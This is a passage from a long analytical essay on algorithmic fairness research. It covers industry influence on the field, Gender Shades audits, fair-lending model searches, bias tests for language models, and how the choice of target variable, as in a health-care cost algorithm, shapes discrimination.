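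Reuse was common, but at most 35 of the 75 papers relied on these three datasets, and the number is lower if any paper used more than one. Two thirds of all the papers used no existing dataset, and about a third used qualitative methods such as interviews. The fit with computer science therefore explains only part of what FAccT published and only some of its fairness papers.

Professional rewards may have strengthened the pattern. When Laufer and colleagues surveyed people involved in FAccT, respondents rated the development of algorithms relatively high for intellectual merit, but considerably lower for its effect on society and as a priority for future work. A young researcher could therefore earn respect for work that colleagues did not consider especially urgent. With only 60 respondents, this evidence is suggestive at best.

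Hagendorff's explanation accounts for a group of favored topics, since privacy and explainability are just as technical as fairness. It does not explain why fairness drew so many more papers at FAccT than transparency did. The COMPAS dispute explains that difference better, because it gave fairness a public controversy that the other topics lacked at the time.

The other difficulty is that expressing a value mathematically need not narrow the discussion. Barocas urges critics not to "forsake formalization", because translating a goal into a formula can force people to state their beliefs and values, and gives them a chance to debate what the problem is. The COMPAS dispute partly supports this view, because until someone wrote down the competing definitions of fairness, ProPublica and Northpointe each seemed to show that the other was wrong.

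### What technology companies gain

In a 2018 essay, the legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that firms gain when the public treats bias as the main problem with AI. Bias looks like a problem engineers can solve, so a firm can promise to fix it and keep selling the product. The firm would lose far more if people questioned the product itself or the data collection it depends on.

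Other critics point to the influence of industry funding. Technology companies sponsor AI conferences and pay for university research, and even scrupulous academics may drift toward questions that suit their funders. Ethicists who spend their time fixing a company's products also tend to accept that the products should exist. On this view, companies can shape the research agenda by supplying funding, data and urgent problems to fix, without telling anyone what to study.

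Some people inside the field share the worry. Respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues objected to the influence of large companies on FAccT, and one said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Another feared that companies would adopt fairness work in ways that barely helped people and gave harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy". These are informed opinions, but the survey did not compare the topics chosen by researchers with and without company funding.

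The company explanation fits the history poorly. In February 2014 a coalition of American civil rights groups published principles for the era of big data, which included fairness in automated decisions. Journalists then brought the COMPAS scores to national attention, and the developer fought the accusation of racial bias. Companies in general have reason to dislike the subject, because a reputation for racial or gender discrimination damages AI as a whole and the major technology companies in particular (*Fuck the Algorithm*, 2025).

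Companies' early ethics projects also had concerns besides fairness. Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology and campaigner against autonomous weapons, describes these projects in an essay excerpted by Public Seminar. When Google was negotiating to buy the AI company DeepMind in 2013, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board. The little that leaked about the board suggests it was mainly interested in the long-term dangers of highly advanced AI. Google later issued its AI principles during an employee protest over a military contract, although the principles did include a promise to avoid unfair bias. Asaro considers such principles "ethics washing", a way to look responsible and avoid binding regulation. He traces the concern with discrimination to a separate group of writers who studied how technology harms poor and marginalized people, and says the FAccT conferences took up their concerns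 in a more technical way.

Powles regards other topics besides fairness as diversions. In an interview with Carnegie Council, she criticized philosophers for discussing a "toy world" because power in the real one is too hard to deal with, and called some puzzles about whom a self-driving car should save a distraction. Those puzzles have had plenty of attention without involving any metric or dataset, so a topic doesn't have to be technical to be convenient for companies.

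Company interests more plausibly explain what happened after fairness became prominent than why it became prominent. A firm accused of discrimination has good reason to hire people who can measure and reduce it, and several leading fairness researchers have worked in industry, including Barocas at Microsoft Research. Their employers may have favored work on metrics over work on whether to sell a product. But a company that wanted to treat its customers fairly would need to hire the same people, so the hiring alone is not evidence of either motive.

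## The case for keeping fairness at the centre

Fairness may deserve its central place even if it became prominent for poor reasons. Its defenders argue on practical grounds that discrimination is hard to prove, that comparing groups exposes it, and that once someone has measured a gap, companies can shrink it and courts can order them to. This argument is strongest for systems that make the same decision about many people, such as lending models. It is weaker for chatbots, and in the United States it has lost some of its legal support.

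### Proving discrimination

A woman who is turned down for a job rarely learns why. The manager may lie about the reason or may not know it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when software is involved. They concede that nobody can tell what a complicated model will do by reading its code. But an investigator can change one fact about an applicant, rerun the model, and see whether the score changes, which she can't do with a manager.

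They separate two programs that people often confuse. The "screener" scores applicants, and the "trainer" builds the screener from past data. People make most of the important choices when they set up the trainer, and a court can examine each choice. If a hiring tool selects fewer women than men, the gap could have several sources:

- the screener uses gender directly
- the developers chose an outcome to predict that puts women at a disadvantage
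- they gave the screener inputs that do the same
- the groups already differed before anyone applied, perhaps because one had worse schools

An investigator with the data can test these explanations separately. Researchers who audited an American health-care algorithm, for example, traced its racial gap to the choice of target variable.

The same reasoning leads to the surprising advice that a model should sometimes use race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than their work deserves. With data on each student's race, a model can detect that Black students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Without that data, it will repeat the teachers' bias.

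Kleinberg and colleagues also think better predictions can help disadvantaged groups directly. In a study of pre-trial release in New York, some of them estimated that an algorithm could in principle cut the number of people jailed by 42 percent with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would gain most.

All of this depends on developers keeping their training data and records and handing them over when asked. The four authors warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now, so their argument is partly a proposal for legislation. Even with full records, an investigator can only show where a gap came from, and the law still has to define which sources count as discrimination.

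### Uses beyond fixing a model

Critics of fairness research say that it accepts unjust institutions as they are and adjusts their decisions. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, accept much of this criticism but defend four modest uses of technical work, which they think even someone who wants fundamental change should value.

Researchers can use computing as a diagnostic, to measure a problem without claiming to solve it. For example, Latanya Sweeney found that an online advertising system was more likely to show arrest-related ads beside searches for first names common among African Americans. On this view, formal definitions of fairness are mainly tools for finding such problems.

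Computing can also act as a **formalizer**. Barocas argued that people have to say what they want in order to write it as a formula. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone, but many risk tools predict any missed court date, including one missed because there was no bus. When the target variable is written down, opponents can challenge that specific choice. In separate work on subsidies for households facing sudden losses of income, Abebe and others compared two reasonable goals, helping as many families as possible avoid hardship and protecting the worst-off family. In some cases, the same households ranked in exactly opposite order under the two goals.

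Technical work can serve as a rebuttal by showing that a policy won't do what its supporters promise. The impossibility theorems that followed the COMPAS dispute are one example. In another case, the US immigration agency planned to predict which visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. Computing scholars explained that no method could measure this reliably, and the agency later dropped the plan.

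The last use is **synecdoche**, in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty policy, but many people read it because it is also about algorithms.

Abebe and colleagues see risks in each of these roles. The four-fifths rule began as a rough warning sign of discrimination, but some employers now treat it as a target and investigate no further. Telling an agency that its software is inaccurate may just prompt it to buy better software. Their defense also covers more than fairness research, since only the diagnostic role relies mainly on comparing groups. A researcher could formalize or rebut a policy without computing a fairness metric.

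### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

The best-known example of measurement leading to repair concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 percent of two existing sets of test photographs, so the researchers assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments.

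Overall, the products were right 88 to 94 percent of the time, but that figure alone would have hidden how unevenly the errors fell. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the photographs and at least 61 percent of the errors. To check whether poor photographs were to blame, *Gender Shades* looked separately at the South African pictures, which were of consistently good quality. Among these, Microsoft's product got 24 percent of darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes.

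The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. All three companies soon released new versions. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
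|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |

The three companies also became more accurate overall, by about 6 to 8 percentage points, so they didn't have to trade accuracy for fairness. Some of the improvement may come from products fitted to this one test, because the researchers had published enough detail for a company to rebuild the set of photographs, though they had not shared the photographs themselves. Independent testing also mattered, because when IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, it counted only answers its software gave with more than 99 percent confidence.

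The comparison shows that companies could close much of a large gap on this test within months, but not that publicity caused the improvement, since nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017.

The repairs may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task auditors had publicly tested them on. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

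The findings led to better products, but campaigners also used the findings to argue against police use of facial recognition, and several American cities banned it. Measuring a gap can therefore help people who want less of a technology as well as those who want to improve it.

### Searching for less discriminatory models

Face++ and Microsoft could make their products fairer by improving them. Lenders may also be able to choose a fairer model without losing accuracy, because there are usually many models with about the same accuracy, and some treat groups more equally than others. Even so, lenders often fear that a fairer model will predict defaults less well.

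American disparate impact law gives firms a reason to look for less discriminatory algorithms, meaning alternative software that would serve their purposes equally well with less harm to a protected group. A firm can justify a harmful practice as necessary and still lose in court if it refused such an alternative.

These alternatives exist because training is partly random. For instance, the computer may learn from a random subset of past loans and process them in a random order. Two training runs can therefore produce equally accurate models with different gaps in approval rates. A lender can train many models, discard any that are too inaccurate, and keep the one with the smallest gap.

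Critics in the financial industry object that such a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. Let U be the gap between groups in the best model so far, after t training runs. Let c be the cost of training another model and b the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one unit. The firm may stop when

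b · E[U(t) − U(t+1)] ≤ c

where E means the expected value, given what the firm has seen so far. Suppose each run costs $1,000 and the lender values a reduction of one percentage point at $50,000. It can stop when it expects another run to reduce the gap by no more than 0.02 points.

The lender doesn't know this expected reduction, so the researchers' algorithm uses the models already trained to calculate an upper limit on it that is very likely to hold. The lender could show that limit to a court as evidence of a reasonable search. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

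That result makes it hard for a firm to say that searching is too expensive. It also means that random retraining soon stops producing improvements. The rule covers only the training procedure that the firm has fixed in advance, and the firm itself chooses b, which in effect sets how much it values equality. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, proposes a wider search that compares different families of models as well as different versions of one.

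Lenders vary widely in how they search for fairer models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors involved in American lending. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Most lenders looked for alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few built thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

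Executives made the final decision, and some refused any measurable loss of performance. One interviewee found this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent over time before they retrain it. Many lenders also kept data on race away from the people building models, for fear of committing disparate treatment, so a modeler could be told to fix a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Withholding this data is almost the opposite of what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend.

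### What the law can enforce in late 2026

Lending provides the best evidence that law can make companies test for discrimination, and this seems to be because regulators inspect lenders. Financial regulators can examine a lender's models without any complaint, while the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly waits for a worker to complain. People who spoke to Black and colleagues said they worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits, and one said of companies in general, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation."

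Regulators also influenced which traits lenders ignored. The law protects several, including age, but one engineer said lenders tested mostly for race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators.

The federal government has now withdrawn much of this pressure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B, its rules for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Like the Justice Department's opinion on employment, the change does not alter the statute. Courts have consistently read the Act as forbidding disparate impact, so borrowers can still sue. But if the interviewees were right that lawsuits worried lenders less than examinations did, many lenders will probably search less hard. The interviews took place before the rule changed, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

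Some local rules remain, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of certain hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties to those in its older discrimination law. It classes many systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, under strict conditions. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

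American and European law have therefore diverged. A legal duty can make fairness testing routine, as it has in lending, but the duty is a weaker argument for the research when a government stops enforcing it.

### Testing language models

Language models produce text, so a tester needs a different way to compare groups. One widely known test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), published in 2021, consists of short stories with multiple-choice questions. In a story, a young man and an old man might both try to book a taxi by phone, and the question might be which of them struggled with the technology. The story doesn't include that detail, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, to test whether the model follows the facts.

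For the unsettled stories, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) · (2 · stereotyped answers / all answers that name someone − 1)

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and correctly declines to choose in 90. If 8 of its other 10 answers follow the stereotype, the score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1), or 0.06. A score of zero means no overall lean, and a negative score means most of the errors go against the stereotypes.

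A name-swap test is closer to the experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The tester gives a model the same résumé twice, changing only the name from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans, and compares the average ratings over many résumés. The test doesn't require knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Names are also associated with age and social class, so testers usually use many names for each group.

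Recent comparisons show that AI models work much better for speakers of some language varieties than for others. In a test of everyday reasoning reported by Stanford HAI, GPT-5 scored 99.8 percent in standard Slovenian and 88.6 percent in the Cerkno dialect. Mistral Medium 3.1 fell from 90.0 to 53.2 percent, which is hardly better than guessing because each question has two possible answers. Comparing groups revealed a failure that an average score would have hidden, even though few people would call it discrimination in the legal sense.

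Developers seldom publish results that would allow such comparisons on bias. Stanford HAI looked at seven leading models and nine tests of responsible AI, including BBQ, and found no published results for most pairings of model and test. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results for more than two tests. Developers do run private tests, but outsiders can't use those to compare products, and the companies in Gender Shades came under pressure because their products were compared publicly.

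A more basic objection is that group metrics fit open-ended conversation poorly. Demographic parity requires decisions to count, and equalized odds also requires correct answers to compare them with. When someone asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce, there is no decision to count and no correct answer. A model could score perfectly on BBQ and still give women more timid career advice than it gives men. Stanford HAI makes the related point that public evaluators rarely score fairness because a metric suited to hiring may make no sense in medical diagnosis.

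The objection holds for conversation, but companies also use language models to rank applicants or sort claims. Those are ordinary decisions, and the older metrics apply to them as well as they do to decisions made by any other software.

### Limits that better methods won't remove

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) lists eight weaknesses in the usual approach, in which a developer picks a fairness metric and adjusts a model to satisfy it. Two are familiar from the COMPAS dispute: the recorded outcomes may be biased, and no single definition of fairness suits every case.

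Group averages can mislead. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Yet in the data Buyl and De Bie give, most departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Averages can also hide discrimination. A lender with equal numbers of lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women could approve every lighter-skinned woman and every darker-skinned man, and nobody else. Comparing approval rates by sex or by skin color would show no disparity, because half of each group is approved, even though every darker-skinned woman is rejected. Testing every combination of traits would catch this, but as traits are added, the groups soon become too small for reliable statistics.

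Measuring bias requires sensitive information, which people who have suffered discrimination may have good reason to withhold. Companies can test only for biases they have thought of, and a method that works in one setting may not work in another. The software is also often only part of the decision. In one experiment, people who saw an algorithm's risk scores rated Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm had, and white defendants as less risky. A company can also choose whichever definition of fairness makes its product look good.

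Buyl and De Bie conclude that technical methods cannot achieve fairness alone, but they still want researchers to use them as one tool among several. One reason is that large datasets can reveal patterns in human decisions that nobody could have detected before. The other is that many of the limits come from the idea of fairness itself and would remain without the software. A loan officer working without a model also has to decide which differences between applicants matter, and usually nobody can check how she did it.

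## The case that problem formulation decides more than the model

Fairness testing usually starts after someone has chosen the target variable. A lender can retrain its model many times and keep the fairest version, but every version predicts the same target. Some critics argue that this earlier choice often does more to determine who gets a loan, a scholarship or a nurse's care than any later adjustment to the model. Their best evidence comes from an American health-care algorithm, where the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled when researchers changed only the target. It is much less certain how often a new target would make that much difference elsewhere.

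### How a target variable can be unfair

Passi and Barocas describe three ways in which the choice of target can put a group at a disadvantage, even if the team then builds the model well. First, the quality an employer wants may be more common in one group than another. That can be legitimate, but the harm is avoidable if a different target would serve the business equally well with a smaller gap. Second, the records may measure the target less accurately for some people, as arrest records do for crime. Third, the available data may predict the target less well for one group. A college that knows a lot about applicants from large schools and little about those from small schools will make more mistakes about the second group.

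Comparing error rates may reveal the last of these problems, but not bad measurement that affects the test labels too.

Sometimes the goal itself is the problem. Many American colleges use "financial-aid leveraging" to attract the best students for the least money. A college predicts how much each applicant would pay and how large a discount would win that applicant from a competitor. Passi and Barocas quote an example from the journalist Matthew Quirk, in which a college can either give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition or split the money into four $5,000 discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four richer students each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, so the college takes in an extra $240,000 over four years.

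A model for this purpose could be equally accurate for every racial group and still move aid from poor students to rich ones. Some writers blame the college, which could have asked for the most diverse class likely to reach a given graduation rate. Others blame data mining for making such strategies easy to think of. Passi and Barocas believe both groups overlook the stage where people turn a vague aim into something a computer can predict.

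### A car-loan project that kept changing its target

One of the two researchers worked for six months of 2017 as a data scientist at DataVector, their pseudonym for a large American e-commerce and media company. The other names in their account are also pseudonyms. Their main case is a project for CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary that collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or a short credit history. CarCorp sells these details to car dealers as "leads".

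CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but nobody had defined a good lead. Some staff thought a lead's quality depended on the person's salary, and others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a lead was good if the dealer could arrange a loan for that person. Because dealers had different rules for approving loans, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

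CarCorp lacked the data to do this. It had processed almost two million leads that year but knew little about which ones dealers had approved, because few dealers shared that information. The data scientists said matching was impossible without it, so the teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had. Credit scores matter a great deal to dealers, but by law CarCorp could not get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads, and the teams decided to predict scores for the rest.

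The approximate scores came as ranges that varied by supplier. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Market research indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so business analysts suggested that the model only had to sort people into those above 500 and those below. But many people were in the 476 to 525 range and could have been on either side of 500. For them, the best model did little better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help, and the data scientist could not tell whether commercial credit data would help unless the company bought it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

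By then "a good lead" meant "a person with a credit score above 500". Each step toward that definition was reasonable, but the two versions of the project would have treated people differently. The matching version would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, although the model would have learned whatever prejudices dealers had shown. Under the credit-score version, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, but dealers might have seen applicants above 500 whom they would previously have ignored. Passi and Barocas don't say which version was fairer, since that depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about dealers' existing biases. They report that nobody on the project explicitly discussed the question.

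This is a single project, which the researchers chose because the changes of target were especially easy to see, and it never affected a borrower. They saw similar changes in other projects at the company. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found much the same pattern when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. ("Bricolage" means making do with whatever is at hand.)

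The people interviewed judged a target partly by its validity, meaning whether it measured what they cared about. They also considered how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether it would work in other places. When a target failed one of these tests, they changed it. One data scientist wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Another had borrowed a standard accuracy measure for a tool that graded essays from one to six, and found that the tool almost never gave a six. Some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get one.

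Several interviewees said they would drop a project if its predictive accuracy fell below a firm minimum. They were more flexible about validity, and more willing to accept flaws when the stakes seemed low. The data scientist who switched to kidney function, for example, was only demonstrating a method, and said they would be stricter in a clinic. Accuracy is a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence, so a team under pressure will tend to protect accuracy. One interviewee did abandon an accurate model for celiac disease, because its training data covered only patients who had looked ill enough for a doctor to test, but the clinic would have used it on everyone.

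### A health-care model that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, with records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the tool's inputs, its scores and its target.

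The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 percent.

Let R be the score, C a patient's actual cost in the following year, and H the number of active chronic illnesses. E[C | R, Black] means the average cost of Black patients with a given score. At every level of risk, the researchers found roughly

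E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. This is the calibration test, and the tool passed it. When the researchers put illness in place of cost, they found

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

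Both results can hold because the health system spends about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may still lack transport or time off work, and the researchers cite evidence that distrust of the medical system and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients get. A model that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

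The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The increase is an estimate of how large the bias was, not the result of a new model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of the target directly by training three models on the same patients and inputs, with the same method, and changing only what each model predicted. The table shows the characteristics of the top 3 percent of patients under each model.

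| Target variable | Black patients, as a share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs that the top 3 percent account for | Share of all active chronic illnesses that they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible and all three models worked reasonably well, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. Switching to the illness model would have made the hospital worse at finding expensive patients.

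Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those they enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost. In the manufacturer's data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores, and the new target cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

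The manufacturer was Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". New York's insurance and health regulators responded to the finding by telling UnitedHealth either to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Their letter objected to the algorithm's target, saying that relying on past spending favored white patients, who had had better access to care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

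Both sides of the dispute over fairness can cite this case. Researchers found the error by comparing two racial groups, and regulators could act on it because discrimination is illegal. Without the comparison, the tool would have looked sound, since sick people generally cost more to treat. But the usual fairness check, which uses the model's own target, had shown almost nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a measure of health that the tool had not been trained on, and they fixed most of the problem by changing the target, without adding a fairness constraint.

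Comparing groups can expose a badly chosen target only if the mistake hurts one group more than another. The essay grader that almost never gave a six could have marked every group down equally. The better target for the health program is still a proxy for how much the program would help each patient. Both the hospital and its critics assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. Testing that assumption would require comparing how patients fare with and without the program.

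### Five traps in drawing the boundary of a system

Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it, which makes code easier to reuse. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit is wrong for work on fairness, because fairness is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, which consists of the software and the people, rules and institutions around it. They had done fairness research themselves, and they describe five traps that others in the field fall into.

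The framing trap is to model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. One example is a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A judge decides whether to detain the defendant, and judges often depart from the score. Suppose the tool has equal false positive rates, wrongly flagging 20 percent of reliable defendants in each of two groups. If judges detain everyone flagged in one group but release half of those flagged in the other, they will jail 20 percent of the reliable defendants in the first group and 10 percent in the second. The developer's guarantee of equal error rates would hold for the scores but not for the judges' decisions.

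In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) find the same problem in studies of how much accuracy a fairer model must give up. Accuracy in these studies usually means agreement with the recorded labels. Suppose 80 of 100 Black loan applicants would repay, but a lender's biased records mark 20 of those 80 as likely defaulters. A model that approved only the 80 who would repay would score 80 percent on these records, while one that copied the bias would score 100 percent. The apparent loss of accuracy would come entirely from the lender's own mistakes. Not every trade-off arises this way, but a lender that refuses to lose any accuracy should first check how accurate its labels are.

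People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting it does not suit. Programmers can use much the same code to predict loan defaults, bad employees or repeat offenders, but what counts as fair differs between a bank and a court, and even between courts. Selbst and colleagues compare this to a development project that took French generators and light bulbs to West Africa, where they failed. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

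The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social idea. Many researchers have treated the four-fifths rule as a definition of disparate impact, when in law it is only the first step in a case. Some questions of fairness don't depend on outcomes at all. For example, firing a particular woman may be legal or illegal depending on her employer's reason.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it. Judges may punish someone for many reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A tool that scores only how dangerous a person is may lead them to give danger more weight. Defendants may also start lying on the tool's questionnaire once they know what it is for. These changes can build up if they alter the data used to train later versions.

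The solutionism trap, the last one, is assuming that the answer must be a piece of technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release most people charged with nonviolent crimes, and would then have less need to score them.

Selbst and colleagues propose that researchers focus on the process of deciding where software belongs, and work through the traps in reverse. A team considering a pre-trial risk tool could stop at any point in this sequence. It would first compare the tool with the existing human process and with policies that need no tool. It might run a pilot to see whether judges follow the scores. It would then ask whether a defense lawyer can contest a score, whether the tool's assumptions hold in this particular court, and whether its definition of the system includes the judge's decision.

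This advice is sensible, but the paper supports it with argument and examples and does not test whether teams that follow it build better systems. The advice also sets no clear limit on what to consider, because almost anything in a courthouse could affect fairness. The researchers accept that nobody can plan for everything, and suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the software.

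### Testing the choice of target

Fairness software is mostly useful after a team has chosen its target. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed to help people make that choice. The simplest alternative is to ask teams about the target they chose. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for what patients need. The reminder will help a careful team, but a team can also answer yes without examining the target.

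A 2025 study of health data, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, comes closest to testing a target before anyone builds the full model. Its method, AEquity, draws on how easily a program can learn from each group's data. The researchers compared the same three targets as in the table above, using 1,024 patients balanced by race, about 3 percent of their claims data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could therefore run the test at the start of a project with little data. But the researchers already knew from the earlier work that cost was a poor target, and someone still has to think of the alternatives to test.

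*RISED* (2026) describes checks on a finished medical model before a hospital uses it. The developer compares the model's scores with a separate measure of clinical need, which must make sense to a clinician and must not depend on the training label. The model's ranking of patients should have a correlation of at least 0.70 with their ranking by need, and no group's scores should be more than 10 percentage points above or below its average need. This comparison is meant to catch the mistake made in the cost model, but the hospital can still use a model that does badly. If the result depends on which measure of need is used, the developer is expected to obtain a better measure.

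Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, asks whether a model is really predicting something that it shouldn't. One British medical school trained an admissions program on its past decisions, and the program learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Under Coston's test, a school would name some outcomes it may properly predict, such as grades, and one it may not, such as race. It would rescale the model's scores separately for each outcome and measure how far they miss. If L is the size of the error and E again means an average, the model passes when

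E[L for race] > E[L for outcome j], for every permitted outcome j

and the difference is too large to be chance. The burden of proof is on the model. Passing is evidence that it does not mainly predict race, while failing may only mean that there was too little data. If a model keeps failing with plenty of data, Coston wants the developers to go back and reconsider the target, or whether the task suits prediction at all.

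Coston applied this test to models that predict law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The standard model passed for gender but not for race, and a version trained to hide race also failed for race. The standard model's predictions correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with the students' actual first-year grades (0.22).

The failure on race is hard to interpret because 93 percent of the students in the data were white. Giving every student a 93 percent chance of being white would produce an average squared error of about 0.07, while giving every student a 50 percent chance of above-average grades would produce an error of 0.25. Rescaling the scores does not remove that difference, so a model could fail the test for race largely because race was so easy to guess, which makes the correlations a better reason for concern.

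These methods work best when someone can measure the thing that matters. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are difficult to measure from those that nobody can observe. A hospital could assess patients' needs in detail if it were willing to pay. A court has no complete record of who committed crimes, only of whom the police caught, so it has no comparable way to check arrests against the crimes people actually committed.

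### When the buyer adapts a general-purpose model

Most of this research concerns models built to predict one thing. An institution can now buy access to a general-purpose language model and formulate the problem itself by describing the task in words. Suppose a clinic uses one to rate how urgently each patient needs to see a doctor. The developer trained the model to follow instructions and may not know that the clinic exists. The clinic's staff write the instruction, choose the scale and decide which scores move a patient up the queue.

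CarCorp's teams argued for months because they had to find a column of data to predict. A clinic's staff can type the word "urgent" without deciding whether it means likely to die, in severe pain or likely to need a hospital bed. They have still chosen a target, but they may not realize it, and the clinic may have no recorded outcomes to check the answers against.

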